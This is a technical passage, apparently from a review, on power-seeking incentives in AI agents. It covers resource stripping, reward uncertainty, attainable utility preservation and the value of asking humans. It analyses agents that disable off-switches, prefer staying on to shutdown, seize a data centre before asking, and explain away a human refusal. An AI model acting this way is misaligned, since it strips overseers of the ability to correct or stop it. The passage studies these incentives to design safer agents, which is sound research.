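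Suppose people live in region h, the agent gives h a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight, and the other regions start with at least m zeros. Under every optimal strategy, the agent then burns all the cells in h, or all but one. If two cells in h were unburned and there was a 0 elsewhere, the agent could do better by burning one of them and using the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no zeros were left elsewhere, the agent must have burned a cell outside h to get the energy for the changes, and it would have done better to burn one of the two cells in h instead.

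Even if h has a positive weight, the agent burns the zeros there or turns them into 1s, with at most one exception, and it may burn 1s in h to make changes in regions with higher weights. Thorstad objects that the weights come from outside the model, and that designers could easily make h's weight large, so that the agent would move resources into h. That would stop much of the stripping. But the people in h may not want their region filled with 1s, and none of the utility functions in this example assigns the highest value to h as it already is.

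### From one goal to many hypotheses

Now suppose the agent is unsure which utility function describes what people want. Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy for a distribution over reward functions is the optimal policy for the mean reward.

The same is true in the regional model. If hypothesis k has probability pₖ, the mean utility of region i is

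Ūᵢ(s) = p₁Uᵢ¹(s) + p₂Uᵢ²(s) + …

These averages still add up over regions, so an uncertain agent that will learn nothing more fits Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, and all three theorems apply to it. The agent is indifferent to a region if what happens there doesn't matter under any of its hypotheses. Otherwise, it is indifferent only if the differences in value under those hypotheses cancel exactly. An agent with many hypotheses is therefore much less likely to be strictly indifferent to a region than an agent with one narrow goal.

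Suppose the household robot needs timber for kitchen shelves and could get it by breaking up old furniture in the attic. Under hypothesis A, the owner treasures the furniture, and leaving it alone is worth 10. Under hypothesis B, the owner doesn't care about it, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Breaking it up for shelves is worth 4 under both. If p is the probability of A, leaving the furniture alone is worth 10p on average, so the robot leaves it alone only if 10p > 4, or p > 0.4.

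The third theorem gives the same threshold. The attic itself is worth 10p on average and the timber is worth 4 elsewhere, so the robot must strip the attic whenever 4 > 10p.

| Probability of A | Leave alone, on average | Strip, on average | Robot that uses the mean | Robot that acts on the likelier hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 4 | Strips | Strips |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 | Leaves alone | Strips |
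| 0.60 | 6 | 4 | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |

In the middle row, the robot thinks the owner probably doesn't care about the furniture but spares it anyway, because it would lose more by being wrong about A than by being wrong about B. The blog post *When Goodharting is optimal* argues, for a similar reason, that maximising the average of the candidate reward functions is generally better than maximising only the most probable one.

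### When the protection fails

Averaging over possible goals can also remove protection that a single goal would have given. Suppose the house has ten storerooms, and the robot is sure that the owner treasures the contents of exactly one but has no idea which. The treasured room is worth 10 if left alone, and the materials in each room are worth 4. Leaving any particular room alone is worth 1 on average, so the robot strips all ten, even though it knows that one of them matters to the owner. If it had been certain that the owner treasured the third room, it would have spared that one.

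In general, the mean utility's concern for a region is at most the average of the hypotheses' concerns:

Δūᵢ ≤ p₁Δuᵢ¹ + p₂Δuᵢ² + …

An agent with a broad posterior may therefore care about almost everything, but only slightly.

Diminishing returns can lead an agent to take fewer resources. If the first roomful of materials is worth 4, the second 2 and each later one 0.5, the robot strips two rooms and leaves eight. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a similar case, in which a robot earns reward in one square under one hypothesis and in another square under the other. If the rewards never diminish, the robot goes to the square that is more likely to give reward and stays there forever, but even mildly diminishing returns make it keep going back to both.

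Cancellation can also result from a lack of evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot whose designer wrote a reward function for grass and dirt without considering lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the environment she had in mind. Because that environment contained no lava, the robot learns nothing about lava's value. If its prior for that value is symmetric around zero, the average stays at zero. Lava then has no effect on the mean reward, even though it is either good or bad under almost every hypothesis. The researchers got the robot to avoid lava by combining its uncertainty with risk-averse planning.

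But risk aversion doesn't always favour leaving things alone. A robot that judges each option by its worst case would strip the attic, because stripping is worth 4 under both hypotheses and leaving it alone could be worth 0. If the robot instead measures gains and losses from the present state of the house, stripping loses 6 under A and gains 4 under B, so by the same rule it would leave the attic alone.

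The result also depends on how the robot compares the units of different hypotheses. If we multiply all of B's values by ten, a robot certain of B would still make the same choices, but stripping the attic is now worth 40 under B. An uncertain robot then leaves the attic alone only if the probability of A is above about 0.87, rather than 0.4.

An unlikely hypothesis can dominate the decision if it assigns very large values. Suppose A has probability 0.9, B has 0.09, and a third hypothesis has 0.01, under which the timber is worth 1,000 and the furniture nothing. Leaving the attic alone is worth 9 on average and stripping it is worth 13.96, so the robot strips the attic despite being 90% sure that the owner treasures what is in it. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents that value some goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering people. He doubts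 that AI systems will be misaligned to that degree. A mixture can produce the same behaviour even if none of its likely hypotheses values a goal that highly. *When Goodharting is optimal* proposes putting the reward functions on a common scale to prevent this, but acknowledges that every standard way of doing so introduces some distortion.

### Resources that help under every hypothesis

For some resources, the probabilities of the hypotheses barely matter. Suppose that under every hypothesis people are better off the more stored energy there is at the end. If r′ is a larger amount than r, then

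p₁[U¹(r′) − U¹(r)] + p₂[U²(r′) − U²(r)] + … > 0,

because every term with a positive probability is positive. The mean reward therefore also increases with stored energy, and an agent that can gather more at no cost will do so, however uncertain it is about everything else. It doesn't need to expect any further information, unlike an agent that keeps its options open in order to use what it learns later.

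Usually, though, a resource matters because of what the agent can do with it. Gathering it then raises the mean reward if some way of using it adds more reward on average than gathering it takes away. This is true if a single plan for gathering and using the resource does better under every hypothesis than leaving it alone, but not necessarily if the resource is useful in a different way under each hypothesis.

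The household robot shows why. Suppose it must charge its battery before it can do either job. After the owner's remark, charging would be worth 4 if the robot knew which hypothesis was true, whichever one it was, because it could then do the valuable job instead of switching off. But if the robot will learn nothing more, switching off is better than guessing which job is valuable, so it has no use for the charge. Once it has seen the cookbook, charging is worth 1.5 on average.

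Conflicts this sharp arise only if using a resource wrongly does nearly as much harm as using it rightly does good. They are less likely with energy, computing power and money, because an agent can divide these among several uses. In the Bit Universe such conflicts can't arise, since no hypothesis gives a region a negative weight. Any mixture of those hypotheses is another set of weights, so an agent that maximizes the mixture burns what it can spare in the same way. The model also assumes that extra resources never hurt the agent, since it can leave them unused. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) accepts that more resources generally help an agent achieve its goals, but allows for exceptions when other agents react to that agent's goals or other properties. For instance, people might refuse to work with an AI that had acquired too much.

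When an agent needs resources, the parts of the world most at risk are those that none of its hypotheses about human values include. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes, all limited by a shared constraint, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and raise an attribute in its objective without breaking the constraint.

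The theorem holds for any continuous objective that strictly increases with the attributes it includes. If every hypothesis is such an objective, their mean is too, and it includes every attribute that appears in at least one hypothesis. An attribute that appears in no hypothesis still falls to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose no level can fall below 0. If the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, it raises each to 7.07 and leaves diversity and well-being at 0. If it assigns a probability of 0.1 to all four counting equally, diversity and well-being each rise to 0.70. At a probability of 0.5, they each reach 3.16, which is below the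 5 each that would be best for the designers.

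## What does an agent do while it waits to learn its true reward?

An agent that will learn nothing more can act on its mean reward alone, but one that expects someone to tell it later what they want should also consider how much it will be able to do once it knows. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues model this situation as a game and prove that the agent's expected value consists of the mean reward it collects before it is told and its discounted POWER at the moment it is told.

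### The delayed specification game

The game is a kind of *assistance game*, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function but only the person knows what it is. Both can see the state of the world. The assistant starts with a probability distribution D over reward functions, which represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

At each step the person either says nothing or tells the assistant the complete reward function. The person reveals it at a random time that doesn't depend on anything that has happened, so the assistant can't hasten or prevent it. The assistant has no other way to learn about the reward. It can't infer what the person wants from their behavior, because the person's only actions in this game are messages.

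Once the assistant knows the reward function, it can follow an optimal policy for it. Until then, it follows what Turner and colleagues call a *prefix policy*. This policy has to be the same whatever the true reward function is, because nothing the assistant sees before the reveal depends on that function.

### Where POWER comes from

Suppose the true reward function is R and the reveal comes at step t, when the assistant is in state sₜ. Until then it collects whatever R gives to the states it passes through. From sₜ onwards it acts optimally, which is worth V\*(sₜ). As with POWER, we scale the total by 1 − γ:

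(1 − γ) × [R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV\*(sₜ)]

Now average this over D. The states before the reveal don't depend on R, so each R(sᵢ) averages to the mean reward R̄(sᵢ). For the last term, we can rearrange the definition of POWER:

average of V\*(s) = R̄(s) + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s)

Multiplying this by (1 − γ)γᵗ splits the last term into (1 − γ)γᵗR̄(sₜ), which joins the sum of mean rewards, and γᵗ⁺¹POWER(sₜ). Averaging over the reveal time and any randomness in the environment gives Theorem 2.7:

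expected value = (1 − γ) × E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)]

The sum includes the state at the reveal because POWER leaves out the present state.

The probability that an action is optimal appears nowhere in this formula.

The theorem holds for every distribution over bounded reward functions. It doesn't assume symmetry or make a claim about orbits, so it applies to an AI's actual posterior. But it doesn't determine which states have high POWER, and an assistant that is nearly sure people want it off may have reason to switch itself off before it learns its true reward.

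Proposition 2.8 covers two special cases. If every state has the same mean reward, as happens when the rewards of different states are independent and have the same distribution, the best prefix policies are those that maximise expected discounted POWER at the reveal. The same holds when γ = 1, because rewards collected during a finite wait are then negligible compared with everything that follows. If instead every state has the same POWER, the assistant should maximise the mean reward it collects up to the reveal. If all states have the same mean reward and the same POWER, every prefix policy is equally good.

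### Three rooms and a switch

Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down for good and entering a corridor that leads to three rooms. Once in the corridor, it can no longer shut down and must pick one room to stay in forever. The long-run rewards for being off and for being in each room are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient enough to ignore the extra step it takes to reach a room.

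The four outcomes are equally likely to be best, so shutdown is best for 1/4 of reward functions. On the observer reading, we should therefore expect the agent to enter the corridor three times out of four.

The distribution can also represent the agent's own uncertainty about its reward. If the agent will never learn more, any room it picks is worth 1/2 on average, and so is being off. It is therefore indifferent between these options, even though it is as uncertain as the distribution allows.

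If it will learn the reward function after entering the corridor, it can go to the best room. The chance that all three rewards fall below x is x³, so the best of them averages 3/4. Being off is still worth 1/2, and the agent prefers the corridor. (The chance that some room beats being off is also 3/4, but that is a coincidence of the uniform distribution. One number is an amount of reward and the other is a probability.)

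| What the agent expects once it is in the corridor | Value of being off | Value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| To learn nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| To learn which room is worst | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| To learn the whole reward function | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| To learn the whole reward function, when all three rooms are always worth the same | 1/2 | 1/2 |

So uncertainty makes options valuable here only if the agent expects to learn something that could affect which option it uses. In the last row, the agent may be very unsure how good the rooms are, but finding out would never change which one it picks.

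Expecting to learn never lowers a state's value, whatever the agent's posterior, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. But the state with more options isn't always the better choice. If the agent already has good evidence that being off is worth 0.8, it should shut down even if it expects to learn everything about the rooms, because staying on would still be worth only 0.75.

### When the reveal could come at any step

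An assistant that expects a person to reveal its reward function at a particular time may need to behave differently as that time approaches. The problem is simpler if the person has the same probability p of revealing it at every step. The waiting time then has a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/p steps. Turner and colleagues recommend this distribution when only the average waiting time is known, because it assumes the least beyond that average.

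A geometric wait also has no memory. However long the assistant has waited, the remaining wait has the same distribution, so it never needs to keep track of the time. Theorem 2.9 shows that it can find its best prefix policy by solving an ordinary MDP with a modified reward function and discount rate:

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × (average of V\*(s))

γ′ = (1 − p)γ

The assistant is still waiting after step i with probability (1 − p)ⁱ, so the mean reward at that step has weight (1 − p)ⁱγⁱ = (γ′)ⁱ. The reveal comes at step t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹p, and the assistant then receives everything it can achieve from there. Collecting the terms for each state gives R′, apart from constants that don't affect the choice of policy.

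Problems where an agent lacks information are generally much harder to solve than ordinary MDPs, so this is a real simplification. The assistant still has to compute the average of V\*, which means solving the environment for many reward functions or a sample of them.

The modified reward also shows how long it is worth waiting. Suppose the agent with three rooms can stand in the corridor until the reveal, earning nothing while it waits. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worth about 0.68 if the reveal takes 10 steps on average, 0.50 if it takes 50 and 0.37 if it takes 100. Being off is worth 0.5 however long the reveal takes. In this example, waiting in the corridor is better than being off only if the average wait is less than γ/(2(1 − γ)) steps, which is 49.5 steps at γ = 0.99 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9.

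An agent with any γ below 1 will therefore act on its mean reward if it expects to wait long enough, but an agent that doesn't discount will favour POWER for any finite expected wait. Even a small chance per step of learning what people want can make it worthwhile for a patient AI to keep its options open.

### Learning a little at a time

People rarely fully explain what they want. They give hints, make corrections and work on the task themselves, and an assistant has to interpret what they do.

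In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) plan by splitting an assistance game into a present step, when the robot is uncertain about the person's goal, and a later phase, when it knows the goal for sure. This resembles delayed specification with a reveal after one step. They call the split optimistic in general, but prove that it is exact for a class of games in which the person's first action can reveal the goal without making the task go worse.

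In their example, a robot helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks, with two blocks left to place. In the first shape, both blocks go at the side. In the second, one goes at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the first shape, the robot gives this a probability of 0.3, and the person places a block at the side.

A robot that takes actions literally assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would be equally likely to start with either block. Its probability for the first shape therefore rises only to 0.46, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have ruled out the first shape. Whenever the robot's starting probability for the first shape is below 1/3, the person can't get that shape whatever they do.

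A robot that expects the person to choose informative actions does better. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have started on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side means the first shape. If the person is nearly perfectly rational, the robot can be almost certain of this. The literal robot has the same prior and sees the same action, but it never learns which shape the person wants. An agent that expects to be told what people want may therefore overvalue its options if it can't understand them when they try to tell it.

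An agent can also learn gradually when the number of possible goals is much larger. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant never receives the plan, so it predicts which block belongs in each position, updates its predictions as the person builds, and uses them to search for good actions.

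With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from about 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others that were wrong for the same reason.

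This assistant does a lot before it knows the goal. Some useful work, such as digging a foundation, requires very little knowledge of the house. A correct block adds 1 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 1, so placing a block raises the mean reward whenever the assistant is more than 50% sure the block belongs there. A mistake does little lasting harm because either player can break the block again. In terms of Theorem 2.7, most of the value comes from mean reward rather than POWER.

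Laidlaw and colleagues also found that inaction isn't good evidence that an agent is keeping its options open. They first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and these assistants built almost nothing. They think most of the blocks an assistant placed early in training were wrong, so the easiest thing to learn from its noisy rewards was to avoid placing any.

### Attainable utility preservation

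Researchers had designed agents that behave somewhat like players of the delayed specification game before the game was introduced. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider designers who write a reward function, watch what the agent does and then correct their mistakes. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment before the designers correct its reward function, the correction comes too late to prevent the damage. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective, even though nobody has written that objective down yet.

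Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could do at each of these after the action with how well it could do after doing nothing. It pays a penalty for the difference. Leaving aside how they scale the penalty, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × the average over auxiliary rewards of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

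Here R is the reward function the designers wrote, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it started with action a. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

An agent that keeps many random objectives within reach will often keep the right one within reach too, because the same damage can hinder many objectives. Breaking a machine, for example, sets back every objective that involves it. In experiments, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

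The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead people to switch the agent off, avoiding shutdown leaves it able to do more than it otherwise could, a change that a penalty for losses alone would miss.

They tested this in five small gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares. In one, called Correction, people switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, so it can reach its goal only by doing that. The agent using the full method left the switch alone and was shut down before reaching its goal. The agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, as did one using an earlier method, *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one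 using the full method passed all five tests.

Even the full method worked only when it compared outcomes far enough ahead. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so a one-step comparison finds almost no difference between doing nothing and disabling the switch. In the paper's illustration, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 under a one-step comparison, but 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount rate used, when the comparison is with actually being shut down. A version of the method that compared only single steps disabled the switch.

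The delayed specification game treats gains in the opposite way. With a geometric wait, Turner and colleagues show in Proposition 3.3 that the best prefix policy maximises

R̄(s) + p/(1 − p) × (average V\* at s − average V\* at the state some baseline policy would have reached)

The agent's actions can't change the baseline's value, so the baseline doesn't affect which policy is best. The agent loses reward when its ability falls and gains as much when its ability rises by the same amount. This looks like attainable utility preservation with p/(1 − p) in place of λ and without the absolute value.

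The difference matters in the three-room example if doing nothing leads to shutdown. Entering the corridor then raises what the agent can achieve under some reward functions and lowers it under others. Averaged over all reward functions, the gains are 0.30 and the losses are 0.05.

| Rule | Contribution of entering the corridor, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Delayed specification game (gains minus losses) | +0.25 |
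| Penalty for losses only | −0.05 |
| Attainable utility preservation (penalty for gains and losses) | −0.35 |

All the outcomes have the same mean reward, so an agent that solves the game avoids shutdown, while an agent that uses attainable utility preservation accepts it. If the penalty applies only to losses, even a small reward for a task in one of the rooms could determine the agent's choice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived attainable utility preservation, or any other existing method, as a solution to their game.

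### Tests in two gridworlds

Turner and colleagues used two of the gridworlds to test whether attainable utility preservation scores well by the game's standard. In Options, a crate blocks the way to the goal, and an agent that takes the shortest route pushes the crate into a corner and can never get it out. In Damage, an agent that takes the shortest route bumps into a person who is pacing.

The researchers compared a standard agent, which maximised the reward for reaching the goal, with a cautious agent, which also had a penalty based on 20 random auxiliary rewards. Neither agent knew the true objective. The researchers scored each agent by adding the reward it had received under that objective in the first 10 steps to the most it could receive from then on. The discount rate was 0.996, so a reward of 1 per step for ever was worth 250.

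| True objective | Options: cautious agent's advantage | Damage: cautious agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives: times the cautious agent did better | 780 | 493 |
| 1,000 random objectives: mean advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random objectives: median advantage | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that objective | −2 | −20 |

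The large advantages in the fourth row are close to 500, which is the discounted total when this objective penalises the side effect by subtracting 2 at every step forever. Turner and colleagues did not find these results surprising, since they had designed the method to pass these tests.

In the last row, the objective is the opposite one, so the side effect is desirable and the cautious agent has wasted 10 steps avoiding it. But it can still push the crate into the corner after it learns the objective, whereas the standard agent can't get the crate out. The cautious agent therefore loses only a little if caution was a mistake, far less than it saves if caution was right.

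For random objectives, the results were clearly positive only in Options. In Damage, the cautious agent did better about half the time, and its mean advantage was about 0.5% of the largest possible score. Turner and colleagues didn't know why the results differed between the two environments.

The tests also can't show how an agent should treat gains in ability. An additional experiment removed the absolute value from the penalty, so that the formula, as written, penalized the agent for gains and rewarded it for losses. The agent still followed the same policies in both gridworlds. These incentives are the reverse of the game's, so good scores in these environments don't show that a method is close to solving the game.

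### Whose options does the agent keep open?

The POWER term in Theorem 2.7 favours both leaving a crate where the agent can still move it and keeping the agent switched on, because each makes the agent better able to pursue whatever objective it later learns. The formula doesn't distinguish being cautious about the world from extending the agent's own influence.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had already found both effects in one agent. They gave it an extra reward for remaining able to do an unknown future task, which could be to reach any state of the environment. This is roughly a special case of Theorem 2.9, in which each value hypothesis rewards a single state. The agent stopped breaking vases and pushing boxes into corners. But in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a person who will eat it,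 the agent took the dish off the belt in every episode, because no future task can involve the sushi once the person has eaten it.

Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive* and show how easily it arises. Suppose the world will change from state A to state B unless the agent prevents it, and the agent can get from A to B but not back. At γ = 0.99, the agent has a reason to prevent the change unless the future task is more than about 100 times as likely to require B as to require A.

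Their remedy is to compare the agent with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and to give it no credit for future tasks that would have been impossible under the baseline. The agent then left the sushi alone and still avoided the side effects. When the researchers replaced exact calculations with a neural network, the agent interfered 0.05 times per episode with the baseline, compared with 0.64 without it. They also proved that the baseline completely removes the incentive to interfere in environments without randomness. But the baseline, like the absolute value in attainable utility preservation, is added to the original aim, and an agent that only wants to do well once it learns the true reward has no reason to adopt either.

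*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a dissertation, covers both effects. Its first three chapters develop agents that preserve their ability to pursue many objectives, and the third uses POWER as part of the solution. The next two chapters present the power-seeking theorems as a warning, starting in the fourth, where POWER is part of the problem.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, and instead constrains harm to the people the agent looks after. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) keeps a form of attainable utility preservation but gives it a lower priority than deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, so the agent's caution about options can't override its deference.

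Sharing a reward with a person also gives some protection. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their first assistants built too little, so they tried training assistants only on the reward from blocks the assistants placed themselves. The researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and have the AI maximise people's ability to achieve their goals instead of its own. They measure a person's power by how many possible goals the person could attain, how reliably and how soon. Someone who can choose among four guaranteed outcomes has 2 bits of power, compared with about 1.6 for three outcomes. Taking the sushi away from someone who could have eaten it would count as a loss.

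Heitzig and Potham think that people's goals change and nobody can identify them reliably, so their AI holds no beliefs about which goals people actually have. It needs only a model of how people would act if they had each goal. This avoids errors caused by wrong beliefs about what people value, but their measure treats every possible goal alike, so the ability to do something nobody wants counts as much as the ability to do something people care about deeply.

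## If the value hypotheses agree on gaining power, is asking worth nothing?

The assistant in the delayed specification game can't do anything to find out sooner what people want. An AI that can ask people questions has to decide when to ask, and one that is about to gain power could ask before or after gaining it. If all its value hypotheses favour gaining the power, asking first won't change its next step.

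### What a perfect answer is worth

We can measure what information is worth by comparing the same decision with and without it. *The Value of Information and Control*, part of a textbook on AI, gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The best plan is worth 77 on average with only a forecast and 91 with perfect knowledge of the weather, so perfect knowledge adds 14. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) traces the idea to Howard, who in 1966 defined it as the reward a decision maker would give up to have a clairvoyant remove the uncertainty.

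Here the uncertainty is about which value hypothesis is true, and the clairvoyant is a person who tells the AI exactly what people want. Let pₖ be the probability of hypothesis k, and Uₖ(a) the value of action a under it. The *value of asking* is

[p₁ × max U₁ + p₂ × max U₂ + …] − the largest value, over actions a, of [p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + …]

The first part is the value the agent expects if it hears the answer and then picks the best action for that answer. The second is the value it expects if it has to pick one action for all the hypotheses.

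The formula is easier to use in terms of regret. Let rₖ(a) = max Uₖ − Uₖ(a), which is how far action a falls short of the best action under hypothesis k. Regret is never negative. Substituting it into the formula gives

value of asking = the smallest value, over actions a, of [p₁r₁(a) + p₂r₂(a) + …]

After the owner's remark, the household robot thinks that the kitchen and the study are equally likely to be the room worth 10, that the other room is worth 0, and that being off is worth 6. Switching off has a regret of 4 under both hypotheses. Going to either room has a regret of 0 under one hypothesis and 10 under the other, which averages 5. The smallest average regret is 4, so a perfect answer is worth 4.

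The value of a perfect answer is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is zero only if every term is zero. A perfect answer is therefore worth nothing if and only if one action is best under every hypothesis that has a positive probability. The sizes of those probabilities don't affect this. An AI could spread its belief evenly over a million hypotheses and still gain nothing from a perfect answer if the same action was best under all of them.

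Asking may take time or effort, and the agent should not ask if it would lose more by doing so than the value of asking. When that value is zero, the slightest delay is enough reason not to ask.

People also give incomplete answers. In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, De Lara and Gossner (2019) represent a source of information by the beliefs it might leave the agent with, which must average to the agent's present belief. They prove that the information is worth nothing exactly when some action that is optimal now would stay optimal after every possible answer. The robot should switch off unless one of the rooms has a probability above 0.6 of being the valuable one. A vague hint from the owner that would move the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, in favor of either room, is therefore worth nothing, although a full answer would be worth 4. Small hints matter most to an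 agent that is undecided. If the robot had started with exactly 0.6 on the kitchen, any hint that shifted this figure would have been worth something.

### Asking permission and asking for instructions

Even when an AI has nothing to gain from asking people whether it may take power, the answer to what they want done with that power can be worth a great deal.

In the robot example, the hallway represents power. If the robot can ask about the rooms once it reaches the hallway, getting an answer earlier adds nothing. If it can ask only at the starting point, it should ask there, because the answer raises its expected value from 6 to 10.

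The zero result therefore applies to a first step only if the agent will learn what it needs before the next one. If no answer will come later, the actions in the formula have to be complete plans, such as "go to the hallway, then the kitchen". The hypotheses may agree on the first step of a plan but disagree on the rest, in which case an early answer is valuable because it tells the agent how to finish. An AI that took over a data centre before asking people what to compute would be following the formula correctly if every hypothesis did favour the takeover.

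If the AI does ask permission, a refusal may not stop it. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever people answer. So if every hypothesis the AI considers possible favours taking the data centre, every remaining hypothesis will still favour it after people say no. The AI then has to explain the refusal as a mistake or a misunderstanding.

Leaving the question until later also assumes that gaining power won't interfere with the answer. In one of the textbook's examples, smoke is useful to an agent because it is a sign of fire. If the agent takes control of the smoke but can't see whether there is a fire, the value of its best plan drops from −22.6 to −23.2, because the smoke is no longer evidence of fire.

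### How much an early answer adds

Often the hypotheses nearly agree. Consider again the agent that must either shut down or enter the corridor, with the same independent, uniform rewards but n rooms instead of three. If it learns the rewards once it is in the corridor, it can choose the best of n rooms, which is worth n/(n + 1) on average. If it learns the rewards before choosing whether to enter, it gets the best of n + 1 outcomes, so asking first adds

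(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

Being off is best with probability 1/(n + 1), and when it is best, it beats the best room by 1/(n + 2) on average. The gain is the product of the two.

| Number of rooms | Probability that being off is best | Gain from learning the rewards in the corridor | Further gain from learning them before the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
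| 3 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1/20 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.41 | 1/132 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 0.49 | 1/10,302 |

As the number of rooms grows, asking what to do with the corridor becomes more valuable, while asking whether to enter it becomes almost worthless. A small penalty for asking first is then enough to stop the agent from doing so. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent has to wait one extra step for an early answer. With three rooms, waiting gives it 0.792 on average instead of 0.75, so it should wait. With ten, waiting gives it 0.9075 instead of 0.9091, so it should go straight in.

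The gain shrinks this way because the rooms' rewards are independent, so each new room is another chance of an outcome better than being off. If all the rooms always have the same reward, asking first is worth 1/6 however many rooms there are. The equal-reward case is more realistic if people mainly mind the AI being in the corridor, whatever it does there.

Thorstad uses the same weakness to object to Turner and colleagues' theorems. The objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. In the corridor example, ten independent dream states would be worth 10/11 to an agent that will learn its rewards on arrival, against 3/4 for three rooms. Thorstad argues that either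 agents would go to Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make them safe, or a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but accepting it means giving up the argument from counting states. An AI with reasonable beliefs about people should also value the dream states similarly, because hardly anyone cares which of them it is in.

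### Power that every goal favours

The table of rooms depends on a symmetric distribution. Tarsney proves several results about power, and only some of them need that assumption.

Tarsney's agent moves through a *decision tree*, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and ends at one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome, and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and compares situations by the sets of lotteries they leave available.

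Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random from the kind of symmetric distribution described earlier. Tarsney also requires the distribution to give zero probability to complete indifference, reasoning that a system that values all outcomes equally has no goals and hardly counts as an agent. Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between two situations. Convergence on power is *weak* if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation as the other, *strict* if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and *absolute* if it chooses the more powerful one with probability 1.

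| Relation | Situation X offers more power than Y if | Convergence on X | What holds for a single goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | Strict, but not absolute | X is at least as good as Y |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y does, and all those close to them | Absolute | X is better than Y, unless the agent is indifferent to everything |
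| Permuted inclusion | X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and others | Weak only | Either may be better |

The first result holds because whatever an agent would choose in Y, it can also choose in X, so X can't be worse. X may be no better if the agent doesn't prefer any of the extra lotteries to its best option in Y. But for any extra lottery, some utility function ranks it strictly above everything in Y, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. The random agent has a positive chance of having one of these, so the convergence is strict.

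Because Y lies in the interior of X, X contains every lottery close to one in Y. This rules out a tie between the best lottery in X and the best in Y. Moving a little probability in Y's best lottery from a worse outcome to a better one gives a lottery that is better than anything in Y and still available in X.

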